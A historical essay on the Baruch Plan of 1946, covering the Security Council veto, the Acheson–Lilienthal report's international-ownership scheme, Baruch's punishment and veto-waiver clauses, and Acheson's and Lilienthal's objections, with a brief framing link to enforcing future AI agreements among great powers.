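# Baruch's punishment clauses and the veto: enforcing atomic and AI agreements against great powers

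## The Security Council veto and what the Acheson–Lilienthal report left unsaid about violators

The Baruch Plan was the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier and long-standing adviser to presidents, presented it on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the UN had created that January to work out how to keep atomic energy out of weapons. Most of the plan came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American document of March 1946 whose central idea was an international authority that would own and run every dangerous atomic activity in the world. Baruch added two demands. He wanted "condign punishment" for states that broke the agreement, meaning penalties that fit the offence and that the treaty sets in advance. He also wanted a veto waiver, an advance promise by the five great powers with a UN Security Council veto not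 to use it to shield a violator.

The negotiations ran until November 1949 and produced no treaty, and by then the Soviet Union had exploded its own atomic bomb. The problem behind Baruch's two clauses remains. An agreement on a dangerous technology is worth most if the strongest states join it, but those states are hard to punish, and five of them can veto any punishment that comes before the Security Council. Diplomats met this problem again over North Korea and Iran. A treaty to limit artificial intelligence would raise it too, because the United States and China would both have to be parties and both hold vetoes.

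### How the Security Council decides

In the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, member states promise to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, but not the resolutions of the General Assembly, where every member has a seat. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII. Once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it may order sanctions, such as an end to trade or diplomatic relations with the offender. If it judges sanctions inadequate, it may use armed force.

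Article 27 of the UN Charter sets the Security Council's voting rules. In 1946 the Council had five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) and six elected by the General Assembly. Procedural decisions needed any seven votes. All other decisions needed seven "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The veto rests entirely on that phrase, and the word "veto" does not appear in the Charter. A later amendment enlarged the Council to fifteen members and raised the threshold to nine votes, but kept the phrase.

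Procedural matters are a small class, covering the agenda, adjournments and invitations to speak. In an early example, on 10 July 1946, Canada asked to join the Council's discussion of a report from the UN Atomic Energy Commission. *Article 27*, the United Nations' study of the Council's voting practice, records nine votes in favour and one against, from the Soviet Union. Canada took its seat despite the Soviet vote.

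Almost any Council action beyond discussion is subject to the veto. The four governments that sponsored the founding conference at San Francisco explained why in a joint statement, to which France also subscribed. They argued that an investigation may start a "chain of events" that ends in enforcement, so the veto has to apply from the start. A permanent member can therefore block the investigation of a complaint, although no single member can block discussion of it. The statement also extended the veto to the question of whether a matter is procedural. On 26 June 1946, twelve days after Baruch's speech, the Council's Mexican president ruled that a resolution on Spain was procedural and put his ruling to a vote. Eight members supported him, but two permanent members opposed him, and he concluded that he had lost. This "double veto" has not been used since 1959.

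A permanent member blocks a decision only by voting against it. By the United Nations' count, the Council adopted sixty-four seemingly non-procedural decisions between 1946 and 1954 while at least one permanent member abstained, and all five have at some time affirmed that such decisions stand. "Concurring votes" could be read literally as requiring all five to vote in favour, and some elected members argued along those lines in 1949, when the Council recommended Israel for UN membership with one permanent member abstaining. In the summer of 1950, when the Council acted on the invasion of South Korea during a Soviet boycott, the other members held that absence does not block a decision either. Moscow called those decisions illegal. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that abstaining allows a permanent member to let a resolution pass without endorsing it, if it dislikes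 the resolution but not enough to block it.

The United Nations Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council decisions under Chapter VI, so that it does not judge its own case. That chapter deals with peaceful settlement, and the Council can only make recommendations under it. Chapter VII, which covers sanctions, has no such rule. A permanent member accused of breaking an atomic treaty might therefore have to abstain from a vote recommending talks, but could then veto sanctions against itself. Even the duty to abstain under Chapter VI has had little effect. In February 1946 the Council's president let every member, including Britain, vote on proposals about British troops in Greece, on the ground that the Council had not declared the matter a dispute. The General Assembly can expel a persistent violator of the Charter, but only on the Council's recommendation, which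 is also subject to the veto.

### Why Washington wanted the veto in 1945

The Soviet Union cast 93 per cent of all vetoes between 1946 and 1969. The United States cast none, because its friendly majority on the Council made vetoes unnecessary. The veto therefore came to look like a Soviet device, although in 1945 it was at least as much an American one.

The allies had argued over the scope of the veto since the autumn of 1944. Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover even what the Council could discuss, while the British held that no state should be able to veto a resolution on a dispute it was party to. At Yalta in February 1945, the three governments settled on the formula that became Article 27, which allowed free discussion but kept the veto over action.

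*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the foreign affairs committee of the US House of Representatives, quotes at length the political scientist Ruth Russell's account of the American government's deliberations. According to Russell, the Western powers saw that the veto would reward inaction just when the great powers disagreed most. American experts spent a long time looking for a voting method that would let the Council override at least one permanent member on questions of security. Every version failed because the administration "was not prepared to allow American armed forces to be ordered" into some unknown future action without American consent. Russell added that even if officials had felt less strongly, they would never have supposed that Congress would hand so much authority to an untried organisation. Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, later wrote that no arrangement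 without the veto would have passed the Senate.

At San Francisco the sponsoring governments gave the smaller states much the same reason. They argued that the permanent members would carry the main burden of keeping the peace and could not be expected to accept a duty to act on a decision they had not agreed to. They also presented the rule as a relaxation, since every member of the League of Nations Council had held a veto on matters of substance and now only five would. Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation was blunter. He tore up a copy of the Charter during a speech and invited the delegates to go home and report that they had defeated the veto.

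In 1945, the United States worried that its troops could end up in somebody else's war. By 1946, Baruch was worried that a violator, most probably the Soviet Union or one of its allies, would escape punishment through the veto. Both worries involve the same veto, so a government that gives it up for the punishment of atomic violators also gives up some of its say over whether, and against whom, the Council goes to war. Wu calls the June 1946 policy a significant departure from what Washington had wanted a year earlier, and thinks the bomb's destructive force probably accounts for it.

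### The Acheson–Lilienthal scheme

In January 1946 the United States had no detailed plan to put before the new UN commission. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the controls and safeguards the country would need. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of the government's wartime science; General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the bomb project; and John McCloy, a former War Department official. The committee gave the detailed work to a Board of Consultants made up of five men, none of them diplomats. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric.

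Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list four sets of proposals that came before the Acheson–Lilienthal report, going back to those of the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944, but the report was the one that lasted. The Board took a little over seven weeks to write it and finished on 16 March. Its formal title was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), but it soon took the names of the two chairmen. It went to the State Department in secret and quickly leaked, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a chronology on a nuclear history blog. The department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion and expressly not as policy.

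The consultants did not believe inspection alone could work, and Acheson's committee agreed. If nations kept their own atomic plants and an international agency merely policed them, only its promise would keep each government from building a bomb. So the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority (the Authority) that would control the world's uranium and other raw materials, run the plants that could produce bomb material, and hold the stockpiles. No nation would legally own any of these, or any atomic weapons.

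Safe work, including medical and scientific tracers and small research reactors, would stay in national and private hands. Those reactors would run on "denatured" material, fuel with an additive that makes it unfit for a bomb until the additive is removed. There was doubt from the start about how much safety this gave. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, the State Department announced that Groves had called together leading scientists of the bomb project to review the question.

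The change would come in stages, starting with raw materials. The United States could go on making bombs until some later stage, and the consultants left the timetable for governments to negotiate. In the finished system, the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one government seized everything on its own soil, other governments would still have comparable plants on theirs.

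### Seizure as a warning

That balance was most of the consultants' answer to a violator. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described the seizure of a plant as "a clear signal of warlike intent" that would leave other nations able to take counter-action "either alone or in concert". The plan would give danger signals, and the United States would have time "to prepare for atomic warfare" if it took over the facilities within reach. The consultants therefore offered security against surprise, but they did not claim that anyone would stop the violator, and Lilienthal later granted that the plan was only a warning device.

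The value of the device depends on how long the warning lasts. Wu reports the Board's estimate as about a year between a seizure and the point at which the violator had enough weapons to pose a significant threat. The reasoning was industrial. The Board envisaged no international stockpile of bombs, so there would be no finished weapons to steal, and a government that seized a plant would still have the production process ahead of it. (Baruch thought the interval might be a good deal shorter.)

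While the group was drafting, one member worked the idea through in a story, which Wu reproduces from Lieberman's history *The Scorpion and the Tarantula*. The Authority has allotted denatured material to a plant in Ruritania, an imaginary small country. Its ruler, the "Pooh-Bah", decides to cheat by removing the denaturants. The Authority's multinational staff, who are watching for this, try to check the plant, but the Pooh-Bah sends soldiers to push them aside and seize it. If he has scientists on his side, he now needs about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile the other member countries ask what happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with conventional weapons. Their planes head for the atomic plant first.

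The story shows the advantage of international ownership. A government that runs its own reactors under inspection can argue for months about a discrepancy in the accounts, but there is no innocent explanation for soldiers marching an international staff out of a building. The violator has to reveal itself at the start, before it has a bomb, and the year begins for everyone at the same moment.

But Ruritania is an easy case because it is small and has no powerful friend, and the other members all agree on fighting it. If the violator were the Soviet Union, "go to war" would mean a third world war, which tired and demobilising countries would have to start over an eviction. If it were the United States, it is hard to say who would send the planes. And if the attackers take over the plants on their own soil, as the consultants expected the United States to do, a war that lasts more than a year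 or so is likely to become an atomic one. The story also moves straight from the unanswered inquiry to the fighting, without anyone taking a vote.

### The report's silence on sanctions

According to Wu, the consultants foresaw that a violation would probably lead to war, but they did not discuss who would start, run or coordinate it, and their report does not discuss sanctions at all. Conant had cautioned them at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council. One member of the Board later said that it would have been presumptuous for a group of technical consultants to make recommendations on something so political. In their introduction, Barnard and colleagues admitted in general terms that they had not addressed many questions that someone would have to ask later, and pointed to the UN commission as the place for many of them.

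This division of labour was reasonable, since five men with seven weeks and no diplomatic brief had enough to do in working out which atomic activities were dangerous and who should run them. But leaving punishment to the Security Council limited who could be punished, whether or not Conant intended that. Under Article 27, the Council could order sanctions or force against a small state, but not against a permanent member or a state that a permanent member chose to protect. In those cases, the only response left was the one the consultants had mentioned in passing, action by other governments "either alone or in concert", on their own judgement and under whatever right of self-defence Article 51 of the Charter gave them.

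## How Baruch added punishments and the veto waiver, April to June 1946

In March 1946, the month the Acheson–Lilienthal report came out, President Truman chose Baruch to speak for the United States in the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was seventy-five. He had directed American war industry in the First World War and had long-standing friends in Congress, which mattered because an atomic treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. He brought his own advisers: the investment bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, the former newspaper editor Herbert Bayard Swope, and the mining engineer Fred Searls. By August the physicist Richard Tolman was also sitting with the delegation, according to the attendance list in the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946).

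Baruch hoped to widen the atomic talks to cover disarmament in general. The commission's mandate gave him some basis for this, since it covered atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Secretary of State Byrnes refused and kept him to atomic energy.

However, the government had already published a report setting out a detailed scheme for atomic energy. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, describes Baruch as constrained by the report's publication and identifies enforcement as his one major change. He could hardly reject international ownership in public a few weeks after the State Department had offered it for public discussion. But the report had no provisions for punishing violators, so he could add them without contradicting it.

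### Hancock's doubt

On 5 April, the day before Baruch formally began his service, Oppenheimer explained the report to Baruch's group at Baruch's home. According to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Oppenheimer considered the proposed system entirely incompatible with the Russian system as it then stood. He recommended making Moscow an honourable offer anyway, to find out whether it was willing to cooperate. He also seemed to put great faith in the American people, who he thought would act quickly if a foreign government broke the rules.

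Hancock wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, yet the other powers had not prepared. He doubted that the United States would have gone to war even with official proof. He thought an atomic attack on a country merely because it had stepped out of line would put a heavy strain on "the moral fibre of America", and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

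This memorandum is the best surviving clue to where the punishment clause came from. The consultants had offered a warning, and Hancock was asking whether anyone would act on it. Conventional forces were also shrinking. According to Wu, the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April, and the American armed services had about three million left in total by the end of June. The consultants' Ruritania story involved a war with conventional weapons and a year to wage it, which needed forces that the United States was sending home. Hancock wrote only of an attack with atomic bombs.

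Fixing a penalty in advance partly answers his doubt, since a government that has already promised to respond has less room to talk itself out of responding later. But in Hancock's own account, the powers of the 1930s knew the facts well enough and lacked the will to act. A government unwilling to attack a violator can also fail to carry out a treaty that requires it to attack. A different voting rule would not have made the Americans of 1936 any readier to fight either.

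### The drafts and Truman's approval

Much of the work passed through Hancock. He wrote eight of the twenty-four papers in the State Department's published collection, *United States policy at the United Nations*, and Baruch wrote two. The papers run from Byrnes's letter to Baruch on 19 April to Truman's memorandum to Baruch on 7 June.

In mid-May Baruch's group met the Acheson committee and Lilienthal's Board of Consultants. Several members of those two bodies objected to the punishments, and the board also wrote to Baruch at about that time. Hancock then sent Byrnes a memorandum and prepared a draft statement. The State Department's Division of International Security Affairs produced a paper, Acheson sent Byrnes another, and Baruch made his case to Truman in a memorandum.

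Time reported in May that American policy-makers had given Baruch "a clear directive". If they had, it left much unsettled, because Hancock's draft and the exchange with Truman both came later. Truman's approval on 7 June, a week before the speech, made the punishments and the veto waiver American policy. The military chiefs' letters to Baruch appear after that approval in the State Department's collection.

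On 12 June Baruch revealed the plan in a secret session to senators including Brien McMahon, who chaired the Senate's atomic committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican voice on foreign policy. According to the press caption for the Truman Library photograph *Bernard Baruch meeting with Senators Brien McMahon and Arthur Vandenberg* (1946), the senators assured him of support in Congress. A year earlier, Truman had believed that the Senate would reject any Charter without a veto, so a friendly hearing for even a narrow waiver was a change. But the caption does not mention the veto, and it is thin evidence that two-thirds of the Senate would have ratified a waiver.

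Foreign governments knew much less. Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, was in New York for the commission's opening. On 12 June he told his prime minister that Baruch's people were keeping the statement very secret (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1946). He hoped the speech would show how far the Americans would recommend the Lilienthal report as a practical plan. Baruch had told him privately that he wanted to work closely with Australia, but two days before the speech Evatt did not know its main lines. He cabled extracts home at midday on 14 June (*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, 1946). Even a friendly delegation therefore had almost no time to study a demand that affected the Charter rights of four other governments.

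Truman publicly backed the speech at his press conference on 20 June. When a reporter asked whether he had directed Baruch to use the Acheson report, Truman replied that Baruch had stated the policy of the United States "at the direction of the President", and he endorsed the provisions as a whole (Truman Library, 1946). This gave Baruch's clauses the status of US policy, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report had never had.

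Some of Acheson's colleagues in the department were still unhappy with the policy a week later. On 27 June, James E. Doyle advised Acheson to confine the talks to what an atomic authority would do (Doyle 1946, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*). He thought it was a mistake to raise enforcement at that stage, and an even clearer mistake to discuss general disarmament. By then the president had committed the country on enforcement in front of the press.

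### Punishments first, then the end of bomb-making

Baruch put both new clauses, on punishment and the veto, in the opening argument of his speech of 14 June. The second part of the speech sets out fourteen numbered measures, which he called the fundamental features of the plan. They cover raw materials, production plants, research, inspection, staff, stages and disclosure, and mostly follow the Acheson–Lilienthal report. None of them deals with punishment or the veto, although Baruch had just told the delegates that punishment lay "at the very heart of our present security system".

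Baruch began with the failure of earlier promises. Governments had renounced weapons or practices without any guarantee, and he thought nobody would trust that method again. He named no example, but he was probably thinking of the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, whose signatories renounced war but set no penalty for waging it. He said people wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He also quoted the November 1945 declaration in which Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons.

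Baruch gave the punishments force by requiring them before the United States gave anything up. The nations first had to agree on an adequate system of control, including the renunciation of the bomb, put it into effective operation, and set up "condign punishments" for violations, which they would treat as international crimes. After that, bomb-making would stop, the treaty would govern the disposal of existing bombs, and the Authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. All of this was subject to American "constitutional processes", which meant Senate approval.

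The consultants, too, had allowed the United States to keep making bombs for a time. Baruch required punishments to be in place, as well as a working system of control, before bomb-making would stop. If a government accepted international ownership, inspection and the loss of its own atomic plants, but could not accept the punishments, the United States would keep its bombs. Baruch did not name the veto waiver among these conditions. He probably did not need to, since he argued that under the existing Charter no one could be punished without the consent of all five permanent members.

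Baruch justified the order by saying that a country needs "more than words" before it will give up a winning weapon. He said it needed a guarantee of safety against atomic offenders, then extended the guarantee to cover users of biological weapons and gas and, with a "why not!", war itself. No system of atomic control could guarantee safety from war, so, read literally, the passage meant that the United States had set a condition for giving up the bomb that nobody could meet. But his formal offer required only a working system of control and punishments for breaking its rules.

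### The five violations

Baruch wanted the agreement to fix penalties for five offences:

1. having an atomic bomb unlawfully, or using one;
2. holding material fit for a bomb, or separating it, without authority;
3. seizure of a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence;
4. wilful interference with the Authority's activities;
5. creating or running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms.

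Most of these follow from the consultants' design. They had described the seizure of a plant as a signal of warlike intent, and Baruch made it a crime. He still treated violations as a signal, since if only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would be giving an unambiguous warning. The list also allows the Authority to act before a bomb exists. A treaty that banned only the finished weapon would let a government collect the material, build the plant and turn away the inspectors without committing an offence.

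The offences range in gravity from obstructing an inspector to dropping an atomic bomb on a city, and a single item covers both possessing a bomb and using one. Penalties that fit the offence would therefore need a scale, perhaps from a fine or the loss of a licence up to war, but Baruch supplied none. Some of the offences would also be hard to prove. Soldiers occupying a reactor are easy to see, but "wilful interference" depends on intent, and a government could blame a delayed visa or a locked gate on a clerk.

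The list also doesn't make it an offence to refuse to join the treaty or to leave it. A state that withdrew before it began separating bomb material could at least argue that it had broken no agreement, although seizing the Authority's plants on its territory would presumably still count as an offence.

Baruch did not say whether the offenders would be states or people. Early in the speech he suggested that the United Nations could prescribe individual responsibility and punishment on the principles applied at Nuremberg, where the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the United States were still trying the leading Nazis. It was a shrewd precedent, because four of the five permanent members had already accepted that officials could answer personally for the acts of a state. The threat of trial might also have deterred people whom sanctions against a country would not reach, such as a plant director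 whose government ordered him to strip out the denaturants.

But the allies had custody of the Nuremberg defendants because they occupied Germany after its unconditional surrender. Trying the ministers of an undefeated great power would require arresting them first. Baruch gave the idea of such trials one sentence and did not return to it when he listed violations.

### A waiver for atomic energy only

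Baruch said it would be "a deception" not to admit that the subject of punishment led directly to the veto. He demanded "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", by which he meant promises to renounce the destructive use of atomic energy and any work towards it.

Baruch stressed that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy control. The permanent members would have kept it for everything else, including ordinary aggression, membership and the choice of a Secretary-General. The waiver would also have applied only to states that violated "their solemn agreements", so it could not have been used against a state that had made no such agreement.

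Baruch's demand for no veto "to protect those who violate" covers a permanent member that shields a friend as well as one that shields itself. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* summarises the demand more narrowly, as a ban on members using the veto to protect themselves from penalties. The difference was important to the Soviet Union, which could still have vetoed sanctions on Poland under the narrower reading.

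The waiver did not clearly cover every violation on Baruch's list. It applied to promises not to use or develop atomic energy "for destructive purposes", but a government might seize a plant, or run one without a licence, and insist that it only wanted electricity. That would be a violation on Baruch's list, but the government's allies could still argue that the waiver did not apply. A treaty drafter could have closed this gap quickly, and it hardly mattered in a speech. But it shows that on 14 June Baruch presented a principle and a list of violations, without a treaty clause that governments could sign.

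Baruch also tried to justify the demand by arguing that a "process of prevention and penalization" was implicit in the statement that the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had issued in Moscow in December 1945. This reading is strained. The ministers' text, which became the commission's mandate, refers to "effective safeguards by way of inspection and other means" to protect states that comply. Punishment could be one of the "other means", but the ministers did not mention it.

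The Soviet view is clearer from the same Moscow conference. Wu notes that the ministers made the new commission accountable to the Security Council in matters of security at the Soviets' initiative. Moscow had therefore made sure that atomic questions would go to the one UN body where it had a veto. Six months later Baruch asked the Soviets to give up the veto on the most serious of those questions.

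### Twelve months or less

Baruch's argument for all this was about time. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. He estimated that in 1946 another country might need several years to produce a bomb from scratch. Once the basic information was generally known and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one of them might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared secretly and had the necessary facilities ready. In private he appears to have estimated three months to a year.

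By this reckoning, the control scheme itself would shorten the warning time by spreading knowledge and working plants around the world. The consultants had accepted this in exchange for a system in which a violator would have to reveal itself. Baruch accepted it too, but he was less confident about the safeguards meant to lengthen the warning time. He told the commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. He said the warning time would depend on how much safety the Authority could build into its plants and how far it could eliminate secret preparations.

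Baruch's twelve months was the time a violator would need to build a single bomb, while the year that Wu attributes to the Board of Consultants was the time it would need to build enough weapons to be a serious threat. Baruch narrowed the difference by adding that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb. The main disagreement was over secret preparation. If a government had trained its scientists and built its workshops beforehand, the year would shrink, possibly to the three months at the bottom of Baruch's private range, and might run out before other governments had called up troops.

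Baruch concluded that violations had to be detected and penalised quickly, which is a good argument for settling the penalties beforehand. Without agreed penalties, governments responding to a seized plant will argue over the facts, then over whether to use sanctions or force, and then over who bears the cost. A treaty that already specifies whether to use sanctions or force saves weeks, which might be critical.

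The argument about time is weaker when applied to the veto. A veto takes no longer to cast than any other vote, and the Council can act within days when nobody blocks it, as it did over Korea in June 1950. The threat of a veto does cause delay, since the other members may spend months looking for a text that the objector will accept. But the main problem is that a veto stops the Council from acting, whether it has ten weeks of warning or ten years. The waiver needed a different defence, that a violator should not be able to block its own punishment. Baruch asserted this as obvious and devoted his argument to timing.

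### Who votes, and who punishes

Baruch did not say in the speech what would happen after a violation. He called for penalties "of as serious a nature as the nations may wish", which left their content entirely to the negotiators. He named neither economic sanctions nor military action. He did mention "preventive action or punishment", and preventive action against a country that is building a bomb sounds like an attack on its plants, but he did not elaborate.

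Baruch also did not say who would decide whether a violation had happened. This omission is a problem because a permanent member that had given up its veto over punishment could protect itself nearly as well by vetoing the finding of a violation. The waiver would have to cover both decisions to work.

Later accounts have added details that Baruch left out. Atomic Archive, for example, states that he wanted simple majority rule on penalties, but he did not specify a majority. If the Council had used its ordinary voting rule without requiring all five permanent members to concur, seven of its eleven votes would have been enough to punish a violator. In 1946 the United States could usually find seven votes, as Moscow could also work out.

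It was unclear which body was to operate without a veto. The N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy*, a news report sent from New York on the day of the speech, took Baruch to mean that there must be no veto in the new authority. That would be a reasonable rule for an agency that runs reactors, since any of five governments could otherwise block its daily decisions. But the speech made a different demand, which concerned the Charter and the penalties that only the Security Council could order. Baruch listed powers for the Authority to own or manage plants, inspect and license, encourage useful applications, and do research. These would let it detect violations, but he gave it no power to punish them.

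That left the Council, or its members acting separately, to carry out the punishment with whatever forces they had and were willing to use. Baruch did not say whose forces these would be, or whether the permanent members would make their promise by amending the Charter or in a separate treaty. American government lawyers took up the second question in July.

Some of this vagueness was normal for an opening statement, and Baruch called the speech an outline for discussion. But he had made the punishments a condition for ending bomb-making, and the other governments could not judge that condition without knowing the punishments.

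### Baruch's motives

Wu links the clauses to the bomb's destructive power, distrust of Moscow, and Baruch's failure to get his wider disarmament plan. She inferred these links about 25 years later, and the documents from 1946 support some better than others.

Baruch believed the bomb was different from earlier weapons. He told the commission that a defence against those had always come in time, but that no adequate defence existed against the bomb. This helps explain how a government that had insisted on the veto in 1945 could ask for an exception to it in 1946, but not why the exception came from Baruch. Oppenheimer and the other consultants knew at least as much about what the bomb could do, yet their plan contained no sanctions.

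Both camps distrusted Moscow. Oppenheimer himself thought the plan was incompatible with the Soviet system, and wanted to make the offer partly to see how the Russians would respond. But he trusted the Americans to react to a violation, and Hancock did not. If Hancock's memorandum is a fair guide to the thinking around Baruch, the punishments came at least as much from doubt about the United States and its friends as from suspicion of the Soviet Union.

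Baruch's speech showed clear traces of the lost disarmament plan. He said the solution was to eliminate war, and he hoped that control of the atom would lead to control of other weapons, just as a man who has learned to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. He plausibly put some of the ambition that Byrnes had kept off the agenda into the punishment clauses. But the clauses cannot have been only a substitute for the disarmament plan, because Hancock was calling enforcement the crux after a conversation that took place before Baruch had formally started work.

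## Why Acheson and Lilienthal thought the clauses would fail, and the case for them

Critics made two separate objections to Baruch's clauses. The first was that they were empty, because no vote can compel a great power to accept punishment. The second was that they did harm, because they gave Moscow a reason to refuse the whole plan. A critic who held only the first view could still accept the treaty, but one who held the second would want the clauses removed even if they might work. By the autumn of 1946 Acheson believed something close to both, though he argued the first much more fully.

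### No marshal and no automatic sanction

On 2 November 1946 Acheson spent three hours explaining his views on atomic energy and disarmament to John C. Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the UN General Assembly. Baruch was pressing for a vote in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had just given a speech on general disarmament. Ross's top-secret *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946) sets out Acheson's case step by step.

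Acheson began by complaining that the public confused inspection, which is finding out what a government is doing, with enforcement, which is making it stop. He thought enforcement was a dead end that had trapped Baruch and his staff. Domestic law works because somebody arrests the offender, but no marshal or sheriff can automatically enforce the law against a nation. Acheson compared this to the position of the American states, and claimed that no federal authority could step into a dispute between them. The comparison is loose, since the Supreme Court does decide such disputes. But if a state defied the judgment, the Court would face the difficulty Acheson described, because nobody can arrest a state.

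Some people argued that governments could control atomic energy much as they controlled the opium traffic. Acheson replied that opium smugglers are individuals, whom governments can readily punish, while the violators of an atomic treaty would be states, which could hardly police themselves. Acheson's reply also applies to Baruch's suggestion of trials on the Nuremberg model, because the government that would have to arrest a guilty plant director is the one that gave him the order.

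Baruch's supporters wanted an automatic sanction, but Acheson said that no sanction was automatic. Even if a treaty declares that an embargo begins the day after a seizure, trade stops only when each government orders its customs officers to stop it, and troops move only when someone orders them to.

Acheson then supposed that all countries had cut their armaments to the level of peace forces, and that a treaty with great popular support obliged every nation to act against a violator. He said the small powers would not be the violators, or at any rate were "not our problem". The violator every American had in mind was the Soviet Union. Even then, if it broke the treaty, the signatories would divide almost at once into two blocs. The Soviet Union would dominate Eastern Europe, India and probably China, and the United States would dominate Britain, Canada, Western Europe and probably Latin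 America. The two sides would be roughly equal, and the result would be war. He pointed out that the world already faced this situation without a treaty.

He therefore called the discussion of enforcement "really paper talk". He thought enforcement depended on whether governments would act, and he did not want to "kid the American people" about it. The Charter provided for armed forces at the Security Council's disposal, but Acheson thought it perfectly clear that they would be no good against a major power.

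This argument doesn't depend on the voting rule. If the Council had voted ten to one for sanctions against the Soviet Union, with no veto to stop it, the ten would still have had to decide whether to fight. Acheson's reasoning therefore counts against both of Baruch's clauses, because neither writing down the penalty nor removing the veto makes anyone willing to impose it.

Acheson's argument skips some steps. He dismissed small violators in a sentence, although the consultants had built their own Ruritania story around one. He also went straight from sanctions to war, without considering whether a violator with a year's work still ahead of it might change course under an embargo or a diplomatic break. This omission hardly affects his main case, because the Soviet Union of 1946 traded little and would have been a poor target for an embargo, but it would matter more for a country that depended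 on trade. The weakest part of the argument is that he treated membership of the two blocs as nearly settled before the crisis began.

### What Acheson would have relied on instead

Acheson wanted a treaty to include penalties. He told Ross that "we obviously must set up an enforcement system", but that the United States should not rely on it too heavily. He favoured having a treaty even if it would help only a little. He objected to how much Baruch had made depend on the penalties, which had become a condition for ending American bomb-making.

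Acheson put more trust in having an international body run the industry. He thought sending inspectors to look around other people's plants made no sense, because they could not tell what was going on until the last stages of production, and those stages go so quickly that it would then be too late. He compared the task to inspecting a distillery under Prohibition, where everything is arranged to trick the inspector, and to proving criminal intent, which is extremely difficult even in an ordinary courtroom. He thought the international body had to operate all three steps: the mining, the production of bomb material and the use of it. Controlling only one or two would be worthless. Foreigners would then work in the plants as operators, and inspection would be a by-product of their work.

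Under ordinary inspection, governments might learn of a violation only a few weeks before the bomb existed, and would have to punish it very quickly. They would learn of it earlier if the plants were under international operation, because the warning would come when soldiers arrived at the gate. Acheson wanted to use the available diplomatic effort to get an earlier warning, while Baruch was putting much of it into what would happen after the warning.

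Acheson also doubted that the United Nations could govern its largest members. He argued that a government rests on acceptance by about 95 per cent of its people and loses its ethical foundation once 20 per cent refuse to go along, and he gave the British in Ireland, Palestine and India as examples. The percentages are rhetorical, but the objection is serious, because nearly the whole community supports punishing a burglar, whereas punishing the Soviet Union would have set one large part of the community against another. Acheson believed that the Russians did not even accept the organisation's basic spirit.

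Acheson was no gentler towards Moscow than Baruch was. He thought the United States could either support the United Nations and patiently try to bring the Soviet Union to an accommodation, or plan to "lick the hell out of them in 10 or 15 years". He thought the country was committed to the patient course and should pursue it without slackening, but he wanted it to prepare for the other in case patience failed. He believed in the threat of force, but expected it to come from American strength rather than from a treaty clause.

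### Lilienthal's warning

Lilienthal reached much the same conclusion from the design of the scheme. When Baruch's group met the Board of Consultants in May, Lilienthal accepted that the plan would provide only a warning and argued that absolute security was unattainable. The board saw the choice as one between a long, clear warning and a short, doubtful one.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey explained the same idea to the public in a June 1946 radio discussion, published as *The United Nations and the Bomb* (Finletter, Shils and Urey, 1946). He said the danger signals would come early enough for Americans to take any action they saw fit. Urey was describing Baruch's plan and approved of it, but his account of its technical side does not depend on punishment.

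The consultants' real disagreement with Baruch was over when governments should choose their response to a violation. The consultants would have let each government take any action it saw fit once a violation occurred, whereas Baruch wanted governments to bind themselves to a response beforehand. From Lilienthal's side, it is hard to see what binding them would add to the warning. Soldiers evicting an international staff are equally visible whether or not a treaty names the penalty, and the violator needs the same number of months to build its weapons.

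But a warning is only as useful as the response to it, as Hancock had seen in April. Oppenheimer answered then that the American people would act quickly. The whole scheme depended on that prediction about public opinion. Lilienthal's board was right to leave penalties out only if writing them down would not make a quick response more likely. Neither the board nor Baruch could show whether it would.

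### Did the clauses give Moscow a reason to refuse?

The board said nothing about violators partly because it was reluctant to intrude on the Security Council's authority. According to the Department of Energy's history, the report also deliberately avoided enforcement terms that would suggest mistrust. The scheme needed the Soviet Union to let foreigners run its uranium mines and most sensitive plants. A government that opens such a negotiation with a list of penalties shows its partner that it expects to be cheated.

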